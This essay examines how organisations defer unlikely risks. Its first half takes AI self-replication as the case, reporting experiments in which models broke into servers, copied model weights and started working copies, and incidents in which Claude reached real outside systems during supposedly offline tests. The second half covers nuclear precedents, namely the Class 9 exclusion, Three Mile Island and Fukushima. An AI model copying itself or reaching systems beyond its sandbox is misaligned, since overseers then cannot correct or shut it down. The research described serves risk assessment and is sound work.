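# Deferring unlikely AI risks: how regulators and companies set them aside, and why they may not return to them

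## How unlikely risks are set aside

Risk management means identifying what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be, and deciding what to do about it. Engineers, hospitals and governments have done this for decades, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now do too. None of them can act on every imaginable harm, so they prioritize. The hard cases are harms that would be terrible but seem very improbable, or that nobody can yet describe in enough detail to plan for.

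A deferred risk is one that people have identified but are not acting on for now. An organisation's backlog is all of its deferred risks, whether or not anyone has written them down. The term "backlog" comes from project management, and risk standards rarely use it. Most risks in a backlog belong there. Deferral is harder to get right with AI because people often judge a risk unlikely based on what current systems cannot do, and those systems change several times a year. If nobody reassesses a risk that a manager rightly deferred in 2024, leaving it deferred may be a mistake by 2026.

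### One risk, from identification to treatment

An AI model might copy itself onto computers that its developer does not control. A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and the software that runs them, so copying both to another machine and starting them there creates a second working model. Developers can shut down a model in their own data centre, but not copies whose location they don't know. Safety researchers therefore treat self-replication as one route to loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

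*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the usual stages of risk management: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Many standards call the last stage "treatment", a broader term that also covers accepting a risk or transferring it to someone else. In planning, an organisation decides what it will examine and how much risk it will tolerate.

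Identification starts with the hazard, meaning a source of potential harm. Here the hazard is a model's ability to break into computers and install software on them. The scenario is the path from hazard to harm. In this case, a model reaches the internet, finds a weakly defended machine with suitable hardware, breaks in, copies its weights across and starts the copy, which then repeats the process faster than defenders can respond. Some organisations apply a realistic-scenario test, meaning they will not act on a risk until someone has credibly described such a path.

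Writing out a scenario like this lets people test each step separately. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, used this approach to build a set of tests called RepliBench. A model that fails some of the component tasks probably cannot replicate itself, but one that passes them all might still fail to put the steps together.

The next step is to analyze the risk by estimating its two components, the likelihood of the harm over some period and its severity. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded in under 5% of attempts on 11 of the RepliBench self-replication tests. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. They did best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves and staying installed. The institute still thought success in real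 conditions was unlikely, and it had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, then tested the whole chain by telling each model to break into a server, extract a password and install a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen, a model anyone can download. The counts below leave out runs in which the model refused.

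| Model and release date | Runs | Took over the server | Copied the weights | Copy answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

All three models could break in almost every time. The improvement was in the routine work of moving about 119 gigabytes of data and getting a server to run it. While that step kept failing, an analyst could cite it as a reason to call the whole scenario far-fetched. Nine months later, it mostly worked. OpenAI's models improved similarly, from no successes with GPT-5 to a 33% success rate with GPT-5.4. In a separate run, a small Qwen model given a single prompt copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes.

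The targets were easy, though. Each had one deliberate weakness and no firewall or intrusion detection, and the researchers gave the models its address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding exposed servers with powerful enough chips.

Work at Anthropic has since put that obstacle in some doubt. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that their group ran a small Google model, slowly, across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each, instead of on servers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes a second experiment with a simulated network of eight machines. A larger Chinese model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight in four of five trials, while smaller models completed single steps but could not carry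 them out in sequence. Based on past rates of improvement, Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026. Gregory Kurtzer, a software executive whom Nolan quotes, called the experiment "engineered to succeed" because the researchers' own software launched the programs, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. His objection is fair, but it bears much more on whether a worm of this kind would work today than on how quickly the small models are improving.

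The 81% is how often a model succeeded against a soft target when someone told it to try. Neither it nor the other percentages are the likelihood of harm. To estimate a yearly probability of harm, an analyst has to multiply by other figures that nobody has measured. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that somebody launches a serious attempt this year, a 5% chance that it finds enough suitable machines, an 80% chance that the installation works and a 10% chance that the copies spread faster than defenders can stop them. The product is 0.08%. With the installation step at 6%, the Opus 4 figure, the product is 0.006%. The improvement in that one step raises the total about thirteenfold, but the result still looks negligible. Ziosi and colleagues observe that estimates for loss of control lack relevant historical data, so real analysts have to rely on expert judgement for most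 of the steps.

At the evaluation stage, managers compare the estimate with the criteria they chose at the start. Many use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) gives a typical example with three levels of each. The severity levels are negligible, moderate and significant, which means serious injury, permanent impairment or death. The likelihood levels are unlikely ("rare or remote"), possible and very likely. Each cell has a risk level, and the organisation sets out in its policy which risk levels it will tolerate.

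The grid is quick to use and easy to explain, but it loses much of the information about unlikely, severe risks. One death and a million deaths both count as "significant". If "unlikely" covers everything under 1%, a risk can become nine times as likely, rising from 0.1% to 0.9%, and stay in the same cell.

Treatment is what the organisation then does to reduce the risk. For self-replication, it might guard the weights, cut models off from the internet during tests, or watch for large outgoing transfers. Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment, and any estimate of it assumes that the safeguards work. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, although the instructions had described a simulation without internet access. Anyone who had counted isolation from the internet as a reliable safeguard in those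 tests had underestimated the residual risk. The company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

Most organisations keep the results in a risk register, which records each risk with its ratings, its owner and the planned response. Ziosi and colleagues add that a good register also records the assumptions behind each entry and how they have changed. For a deferred risk, these assumptions may be the most useful part of the entry, because a rating of "unlikely" alone gives a later reader nothing to check. If the entry explains that the risk is unlikely because no model can yet install a working copy of itself on another machine, the reader can test whether that is still true.

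### Excluded, accepted, deferred or watched

People say that an organisation "is not addressing" a risk when they may mean any of four different things.

An organization may have excluded the risk from scope. The maker of a chess program that never touches a network can leave self-replication out during planning, and nobody will object. Of the four ways to set a risk aside, exclusion leaves the smallest record, because nobody rates an excluded risk and no estimate exists that could later turn out to be wrong.

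The organisation may have accepted the risk. This means that someone analysed it, compared it with the criteria and decided that it was tolerable, and that a named person is responsible for the decision. Acceptance need not be permanent. Pouget and Zuhdi point out that manufacturers in many regulated sectors must monitor a product after sale and update the risk file if the original estimate proved too low.

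Deferring a risk is a weaker judgement than finding it tolerable. The manager has decided only that the risk is less urgent than other work, or too poorly understood to treat well. An organisation that watches a risk goes further than deferral by attaching a review trigger, which is a date, event or measurement that obliges someone to reassess the risk. A trigger for self-replication might require reassessment on 1 June, or as soon as any model completes the full chain against a defended server.

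Whether an organisation defers a risk or watches it largely determines what happens later. If nothing triggers a review, the organisation returns to a deferred risk only when somebody happens to remember it. After a few years, it has in effect accepted the risk without anyone deciding to do so.

Self-replication has already moved between these categories. Several AI companies publish a frontier safety framework, a set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. These usually set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues trace how two of these frameworks have treated self-replication. Anthropic at first listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reclassified it in 2024 as a "checkpoint" that did not require them, and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it from the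 capabilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Both companies remained aware of the subject, as the television boxes show. But a researcher who studies a risk cannot stop a launch, whereas under the earlier rules a test result could have required more safeguards.

### Why waiting is often right

The simplest argument for deferring unlikely risks is that staff and money are limited. Ziosi and colleagues list proportionality among the principles of risk management, along with ranking risk reduction efforts so that resources go where they are most needed. A safety team that works on unlikely risks has less time for fraud or for models that give dangerous medical advice, harms that may already be happening.

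Some invented figures show how strong this argument can be. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would halve the chance of a $1 billion loss. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the safeguard saves an average of $500,000 a year, a twentieth of its cost. It pays for itself only if the chance is at least 2%. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical and highly uncertain settings because it doesn't handle public goods and unquantifiable harms well. That is a reason to distrust the exact break-even point, but the safeguard would still cost $10 million a year.

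False alarms do harm beyond wasting money. Precautions can slow useful products and shut out legitimate users, and a team that has raised several false alarms will struggle to be taken seriously the next time. Kurtzer made this kind of objection to the Anthropic experiment, asking people to stop confusing speculative scenarios with demonstrated capabilities. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also quotes sceptics of the Air experiment, including Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who described the result as "more a worm with a planner attached", meaning an addition to a familiar kind of malicious software for which defences already exist.

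Waiting can also produce better safeguards. Someone designing defences against self-replication in 2023 would probably have pictured a giant model escaping from its developer's data centre, and would have spent money on guarding its weights and on identity checks at cloud providers. Neither does much to stop a small model that anyone can download and run on a TV box. The details of an attack are also hard to predict. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the models used several methods to transfer the weights, and some downloaded them unprompted from a public website, so an alarm tuned to one method would have missed the others.

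However, the scenario also changed while people were waiting, and a team that watched only for the 2023 version would have been watching for the wrong threat. The argument from better design therefore supports deferral only where someone keeps studying the threat.

Dismissing self-replication early on was therefore reasonable given the evidence at the time. Models failed most of the component tests in 2023, nobody had seen one try to escape unprompted, and other harms were more immediate. Some of those grounds have since weakened. When Anthropic assessed its Opus 4.6 model, it included self-exfiltration (a model copying itself to outside servers) among eight routes to catastrophic sabotage and judged the overall risk "very low but not negligible", as the news site SOFX reported. Much of the company's confidence rested on the model's continuity with earlier ones already in wide use. Continuity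 is decent evidence of how a model is inclined to behave but much weaker evidence of what it can do, and Opus 4.6's success rate in the replication test jumped from 16% to 81%.

### What a likelihood threshold does

A likelihood threshold is a probability below which an organisation does not act on a risk. Older industries set very low thresholds for the worst outcomes. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, operators must reduce the risk to as low as is reasonably practicable (ALARP).

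These limits belong to particular kinds of catastrophe. Trouble starts when an organisation applies one cut-off to harms of every size. Take a threshold of 1% a year and two illustrative risks:

| | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Under a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Dropped |
| Risk B | 50% | 100 | 50 | Kept |

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. By that measure Risk A is twenty times as serious as Risk B, yet the manager has dropped it. But when the probability is a guess, so is the expected loss, and anyone can make a far-fetched danger look urgent by imagining enough victims. It is therefore reasonable to ask for a credible scenario before acting on Risk A, but not to ignore severity altogether.

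Organisations also apply thresholds to one risk at a time, even though they face all their risks together. Suppose a backlog holds twenty independent risks, each with a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year. Each falls below the 1% threshold, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. A manager who sets aside all twenty has therefore accepted a 9.5% yearly chance of disaster, even if they would never accept a single risk that large.

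The figure assumes that the risks are independent. If all twenty came from one cause, say a sudden jump in the hacking ability of AI models, the chance of at least one disaster could be as low as 0.5%, but all twenty would then happen together. Either way, the expected rate is one disaster every ten years.

Whether a risk falls below the threshold for action also depends on how finely assessors divide it. An assessor who lists self-replication as a single risk with a 2% chance must act on it, but could defer it by listing four versions at 0.5% each (escape from a data centre, a criminal's worm, a state's worm, household devices), even though the overall risk is the same. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that frontier AI risks may involve a family of interacting harmful scenarios rather than a single dominant one, which would make it easy to split them this way in good faith.

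Risk can also build up over a series of releases. AI developers often assess marginal risk, the risk a new model adds compared with a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect when the baseline keeps moving. If each release raises a risk by 30% over the previous one and assessors accept each increase as tolerable, the risk after five releases is 3.7 times its original level.

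### When the risk is growing

So far the probabilities have stood still. Suppose now that a risk starts at a yearly probability p₀ and doubles every d months. After t months it stands at p₀ × 2^(t/d), and it reaches a threshold T after

t = d × log₂(T / p₀) months.

If a risk starts at a probability of 0.1% and doubles every six months, it has to grow tenfold to reach a threshold of 1%. That takes about 3.3 doublings, or 20 months.

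With an annual review, the reviewers find a risk of 0.4% at month 12, well under the organisation's limit, and leave it deferred, as their rule requires. At month 24 they find 1.6% and order safeguards. If the safeguards take nine months to build, they are ready at month 33, more than a year after the risk passed the limit. By then the risk is about 4.5%, over four times the limit, even though everybody followed the procedure.

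To be ready at month 20, work had to start near month 11, when the risk was about 0.35%. If safeguards take L months and the risk doubles every d months, work has to start by the time the risk reaches T × 2^(−L/d), which is below the threshold T. If reviewers check only every R months, the risk can pass that level the day after a review, so they need to use a lower starting point of T × 2^(−(L+R)/d). This is 0.25% with quarterly reviews and about 0.09% with annual reviews. The risk began at 0.1%, so an organisation that reviews it once a year would have to start work immediately to be sure of finishing in time.

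The results depend heavily on the doubling time. The table keeps the same starting point, threshold, annual review and nine-month building time.

| Doubling time | Reaches 1% | Annual review notices | Safeguards ready | Risk by then | Work had to start by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Month 10 | Month 12 | Month 21 | 12.8% | Month 1 |
| 6 months | Month 20 | Month 24 | Month 33 | 4.5% | Month 11 |
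| 12 months | Month 40 | Month 48 | Month 57 | 2.7% | Month 31 |
| No growth | Never | Never | Not needed | 0.1% | Never |

The doubling is an assumption, because nobody has ever measured the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe. Researchers have measured models' abilities instead. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, and the UK AI Security Institute has since reported a doubling time of a few months, which has itself grown shorter. But the probability of a catastrophe depends on more than ability. It could hold steady while ability rises quickly if patching or monitoring improves, or if nobody wants to launch an attack. It could also jump with a single release, as the installation step did, and then no smooth curve would have given warning.

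Some evidence about lead time doesn't depend on guessing probabilities. The institute's report describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders know of or anticipate a dangerous capability and when malicious users can access it in practice. The report also cites external estimates that openly available models trail the best proprietary ones by four to eight months. If defenders start only when a leading model first shows the capability, and their safeguards take nine months as in the example, they finish one to five months after an openly available model has the same capability.

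Waiting works well when a risk is flat or falling. If the chance stays at 0.1%, the annual reviewers are right every time, and a team that began building at month 11 has spent its money preparing for a threshold the risk never reaches. If the chance halves every six months, it will be near 0.01% by month 20, and the manager who did nothing made the best decision. Nobody can tell from the 0.1% on the first day whether the risk is rising, flat or falling. A second measurement some months later would begin to show which.

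## Nuclear accidents and tsunamis judged too unlikely

Reactors and undersea faults change little from year to year, so when experts change their minds about a nuclear risk, they have usually learned something new. This section describes what two organisations did with such knowledge. American regulators left the worst reactor accidents out of environmental reviews for more than eight years, during which one of those accidents happened. A Japanese power company calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could flood its plant at Fukushima, and it was still studying the question when a tsunami flooded the plant in 2011.

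### Class 9

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) required American federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. On 1 December 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then licensed reactors, proposed an annex to its rules to set out which nuclear plant accidents these descriptions should cover. The annex sorted accidents into nine classes.

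| Class | Accidents | In environmental reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trivial incidents | Left out as trivial |
| 2 | Small releases outside the containment building | Assessed |
| 3 | Failures in the radioactive waste system | Assessed |
| 4 | Radioactive material escaping into the cooling water of a boiling-water reactor | Assessed |
| 5 | The same in a pressurised-water reactor, including leaks into its second water circuit | Assessed |
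| 6 | Refuelling accidents, such as a dropped fuel bundle | Assessed |
| 7 | Accidents with spent fuel | Assessed |
| 8 | The accidents the plant's safety systems were designed to handle, such as a broken cooling pipe | Assessed |
| 9 | Several failures in succession, worse than the design allowed for | Left out as too improbable |

In practice, Class 9 meant a core melt. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and if every cooling system fails, the fuel melts and can release large amounts of radioactivity.

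*Accident Considerations Under NEPA*, a paper by Denton, the official in charge of reactor regulation, reprints the annex. Its assumptions for minor accidents are precise. For a dropped fuel bundle, a company had to assume that gas escaped from one row of fuel pins a week after shutdown, that the surrounding water cut the iodine by a factor of 500, and that charcoal filters caught 99% of what was left. The AEC covered Class 9 accidents in a single paragraph, which conceded that the consequences could be severe but called the probability "so small that their environmental risk is extremely low". It argued that because of multiple barriers, quality assurance, testing and conservative design, such accidents "are, and will remain, sufficiently remote in probability". This was partly a prediction, and the AEC named no event or date that would prompt anyone to check it.

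The paragraph was not based on any calculation. People who commented on the proposal pointed this out at once, according to *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1980), the policy statement that eventually replaced the proposal. The statement came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes an older estimate, from a 1957 government study of a major accident that would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The AEC polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

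AEC officials knew they had little basis for estimating the probability of Class 9 accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC's safety claims, later obtained internal papers and quoted them in a legal brief. In April 1972, four months after the proposal, the AEC's head of reactor licensing wrote that attaching technically defensible probabilities to these accidents was "not possible at this time". A few weeks earlier, Stephen Hanauer, a senior technical adviser, had noted that until a proper study was done, the agency could only "wave arms and talk loud".

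In a later memo, from 1975, Hanauer wrote that regulators had turned down reactors at three sites because too many people lived nearby, and that one consideration "in the backs of everybody's minds" was that very large accidents were possible. So regulators did take Class 9 accidents into account when deciding where a plant could go, but they didn't discuss them in the documents meant to tell the public about the plant's risks. That is better than ignoring the risk altogether, though outsiders can't examine an informal judgement of this kind.

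The annex never became a final rule. The AEC did not answer the comments, and in 1974 it described the annex as "still under consideration". Staff applied it anyway, with few exceptions. Denton estimated that writing the accident section for a plant took about one working day.

Courts accepted the arrangement. In 1975 a federal appeals court reasoned that some events are so improbable as to be "almost totally unworthy of consideration". That principle is hard to dispute, but the Union of Concerned Scientists noted that the challengers in the case had offered no evidence against the AEC's view of the probability. By the end of 1978, the unsupported 1971 statement had become something like settled law. In *Hodder v. NRC* (1978), as summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter, judges cited earlier decisions to support the view that the NRC need not consider Class 9 accidents because they were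 extremely improbable.

A few unusual projects did get a fuller review. When one company wanted to build floating nuclear plants, the NRC's staff concluded that a meltdown was no more likely at sea than on land. But a molten core could fall into the water and spread contamination by a route that land-based plants lacked, so the staff examined Class 9 accidents for the floating plants. This difference in consequences justified the review, and it is also a good reason to doubt a rule that left consequences out.

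### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The AEC did commission the missing calculation. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led a team of 60 people for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. Their report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), used two techniques borrowed from the defence and space programmes. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts from a failed system and works backwards through the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could have caused the failure. With failure rates for the parts, the team could estimate the probability of each path and add up the probabilities of those that ended in a meltdown.

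The total came to about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors running, as planners expected by 1980, the chance of a melt would be one in 200 each year. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one melt would be 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^3,000, or about 14%, which is hard to describe as "extremely low".

Rasmussen's team was still reassured, because they expected most meltdowns to do little harm outside the plant. The most likely outcome was less than one death and under $1 million in damage to other people's property. With 100 reactors operating, they put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. They estimated that their accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five.

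Critics objected most to that last figure. The NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed sparse data, some wrong statistical methods and the treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems at once.

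A common cause can make backup systems far more likely to fail together than their individual failure rates suggest. Suppose two backup pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million attempts. But if a flood or a maintenance error disables both once in 10,000 attempts, the real rate is about a hundred times higher. An analyst who overlooked that shared cause would not discover the omission by checking the arithmetic.

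Lewis and colleagues praised the study's methods and wanted the NRC to use them more. They also listed errors that overstated the risk, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, industry analysts at Science Applications, Inc. concluded that Rasmussen's average was most likely twelve times too high, but that his error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. A comparison with operating experience, *WASH-1400* (1981), reported that the industry's research institute thought the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily by much.

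If the true uncertainty was a factor of 50, the rate could be anywhere from one core melt per million reactor-years to one per 400. At the upper end, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a melt every four years on average. There was too little operating experience to rule this out. Lewis and colleagues counted some 300 reactor-years with the largest commercial reactors and no melts. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, that record gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one per 100 reactor-years.

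In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group that quotes its statement, the agency no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. Environmental reviews had started citing the study in the mid-1970s, after relying for years on the unsupported assertion in the annex. The exclusion nonetheless remained in place after the NRC's statement.

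### Three Mile Island and the 1980 policy

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation from their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although it took years to establish how much.

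The accident was a small leak that followed an ordinary disturbance and was made worse by human error. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting these three contributors to risk when it set its priorities, even though Rasmussen's team had already identified them as important in a report the NRC had paid for.

The Three Mile Island accident showed that a chain of mundane failures could take a plant beyond what its designers had planned for. The containment building held and little radiation escaped, so the accident did not show that such failures devastate the surroundings. It also did not refute Rasmussen's estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a melt in 300 reactor-years has a 1.5% chance, so it would be surprising but not impossible, and the molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel.

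Environmental statements issued just after the accident still followed the old practice, with a note that they had not taken the accident into account. Denton then gave the commissioners four options. They could change nothing, or they could move "TMI-2 type accidents", which he said must now count as credible, into Class 8 and keep ignoring a smaller Class 9. They could drop the classes and assess accidents plant by plant, or write one general analysis for all plants. Denton said the second option had the advantage of "maintaining a semblance of continuity with past practice". It would also have repeated the original mistake, moving the boundary only far enough to include the accident that had already happened. Denton rejected it because nobody could yet say where the new boundary should lie, and recommended dropping the classes.

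The NRC agreed and published the new policy in June 1980. The first reason it gave was that the annex excluded the accidents that, according to the Reactor Safety Study, dominated the risk. From then on, environmental statements had to cover core melts, give roughly equal attention to the probability of a release and to its consequences, consider causes outside the plant, and identify the major uncertainties.

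The commissioners did not reopen finished reviews. They expected the new analyses to reach much the same conclusions and said that the change did not imply a lack of confidence in earlier statements. Two of the five, Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, objected that those sentences were inconsistent with an even-handed reappraisal of what they called the "former, erroneous position". Their objection was reasonable because the majority was predicting the results of analyses that nobody had yet done.

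People argued for years over what had to be done once a report had described an accident. In a later case, summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, a court held that the NRC had not adequately considered design changes that would make a severe accident less harmful.

### The wave TEPCO calculated

In July 2002 the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term earthquake forecast for the sea floor off Japan's Pacific coast, where the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The forecast covered tsunami earthquakes, which raise a much larger wave than their shaking would suggest. Three had struck along the Japan Trench in about 400 years, and the forecasters judged that another could occur anywhere along it, including off Fukushima, where none was on record. They put the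 chance of one within 30 years at about 20% for the whole area and about 6% for any one segment.

In 2006 Japan revised its guidelines for earthquake safety, and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told operators to recheck existing plants against them, including for tsunami safety. NISA largely let the companies set the pace. As part of this work, a TEPCO subsidiary fed the 2002 forecast into a computer model of the coast in 2008 and got a maximum wave of 15.7 metres.

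| At Fukushima Daiichi | Metres above sea level |
|---|---|
| Ground beside the seawater cooling pumps | 4 |
| Tsunami the plant was prepared for, as TEPCO revised it in 2009 | 6.1 |
| Ground beneath the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 | 10 |
| Flood level in March 2011 | 14 |
| Wave calculated in 2008 | 15.7 |

A wave of that height would reach well above the floors of the buildings that housed emergency generators and electrical panels. All of this equipment was in its path, so the backups would fail together, as in the example of the two pumps.

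In July 2008 TEPCO's managers decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose method the industry used for tsunami estimates, to study whether to take the forecast into account. They had reasons to ask, since a seawall would be expensive and the forecast assumed that a type of earthquake could happen in a place where it had only happened elsewhere before. But they set no deadline for a decision and did nothing to protect the plant during the study. They could have sealed doors or kept spare batteries and pumps on higher ground without settling the seismology first.

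By March 2011 the company had pushed back its internal target for finishing the recheck from 2009 to 2016. It gave the 15.7-metre figure to NISA on 7 March. Four days later a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant's outside power lines, and the tsunami that followed flooded the generators, pumps and wiring. Units 1 to 3 melted down. More than 100,000 people left their homes. The only emergency power supply at the plant that kept running through the flood was an air-cooled generator at Unit 6.

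### What the inquiries and courts decided

Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, which interviewed 1,167 people. Its report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), called the accident "manmade" and its direct causes foreseeable. TEPCO and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, and the regulator NISA knew that TEPCO had not prepared for one. TEPCO also had not begun the required earthquake reinforcements on Units 1 to 3. The commission blamed collusion between the company, the regulators and the government more than any individual's incompetence. ABC News' *Japan Investigation Finds Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Man-Made'* (2012) quotes its finding that TEPCO "intentionally postponed" protective measures.

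The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put more weight on beliefs. In the foreword to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, its director general, Yukiya Amano, partly blamed a widespread assumption that Japanese plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable". Planners had also assumed that no plant would lose all its power for more than a short time, and had not considered a crisis at several reactors at once. According to a news report carried by ICSF, the agency found that when a tsunami estimate came in at around 15 metres, TEPCO and NISA decided that further studies were needed. TEPCO took no interim measures, and International Business Times quotes the agency's finding that NISA did not require any. According to SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, the IAEA drew the wider lesson that historical records alone are not enough to establish how large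 the worst natural event could be, and that operators must respond promptly when an estimate rises.

Japanese courts spent years on a narrower question: was the 2002 forecast good enough to oblige anyone to act? They did not agree.

| Date | Court and case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court, criminal charges against three executives | Acquitted |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court, evacuees' claims against the state | State not liable, by 3 to 1 |
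| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court, shareholders' suit | Four executives ordered to pay 13 trillion yen |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court, criminal appeal | Acquittals upheld |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court, criminal appeal | Acquittals of the two surviving defendants final |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court, shareholders' suit | Payment order overturned |

In 2019, judges found that the executives could not have foreseen the earthquake and tsunami, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. They doubted that the forecast was "objectively reliable", as quoted in *News Watch*, published by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC. CNIC objects that the court ignored that the executives had delayed and rejected measures their own employees had requested. In 2022, the judges in the shareholders' case found that the same forecast had "a considerable scientific reliability"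 because leading researchers had compiled it. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), they held that a nuclear operator must prevent an accident that could ruin the country, even if the possibility is remote. They also condemned the referral to the civil engineers as a way to delay action.

The courts rejected that view. When the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals, it agreed that a tsunami that large was unforeseeable, Newsday reported. The Japan Times (2025) noted that the case ended with nobody held criminally responsible. Three months later, the Tokyo High Court overturned the 13 trillion yen order (about $90 billion). *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (MarketBeat, 2025) reports that the court reasoned mainly that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that demanded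 immediate safety measures. The shareholders said they would appeal.

The courts disagreed partly because they had different actions in mind. The criminal judges asked whether the executives had a duty to shut the plant down, and shutting down a large power station is a lot to demand based on a disputed forecast. The judges in the shareholders' case considered cheaper steps, which a weaker forecast can justify. Arguing that a risk is "too uncertain to require action" is therefore incomplete without specifying the action. Criminal courts also set a high bar for convicting individuals, so an acquittal does not mean that the company managed the risk well.

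### Two different failures, and how far hindsight misleads

The AEC excluded Class 9 accidents by rule, so applicants no longer had to consider them. When Rasmussen's team later found that core melts dominated the risk, the finding did not lead regulators to reopen the rule. TEPCO, by contrast, had not excluded the risk. Its managers knew of a specific warning that gave a height in metres, but it came with no deadline for a response and no protection in the meantime. A conscientious reviewer would have found the problem quickly in TEPCO's files in 2010, whereas an American environmental report from 1978 would have given that reviewer only a paragraph explaining why Class 9 accidents were not considered.

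Criticism of the American exclusion depends little on hindsight. When the annex appeared, commenters objected that it had no analysis behind it, and officials privately conceded this within months, before the accident at Three Mile Island. Nobody has shown that the exclusion caused the accident, or that a chapter on core melts in the environmental report would have kept the valve from sticking or led to better training for the operators. But the exclusion did harm the public's and the regulators' understanding of the risk, and it would have done the same harm without an accident.

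The 15.7-metre estimate for Fukushima was close to the actual flood of 14 metres partly by luck. According to the report carried by ICSF, the analysis assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake. The actual earthquake was magnitude 9, which releases about eleven times as much energy. In the 2022 case on the state's liability, the Supreme Court's majority reasoned that a seawall built for the predicted wave would probably not have stopped the real one, which was larger and came from other directions as well. TEPCO might not have finished such a wall in 32 months anyway.

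TEPCO was also unlucky. If the forecast was right, the chance of a tsunami earthquake on that segment between July 2008 and March 2011 was only about 0.5%. Most companies that made the same decision would have had no accident in that period, so no commission would have examined their files.

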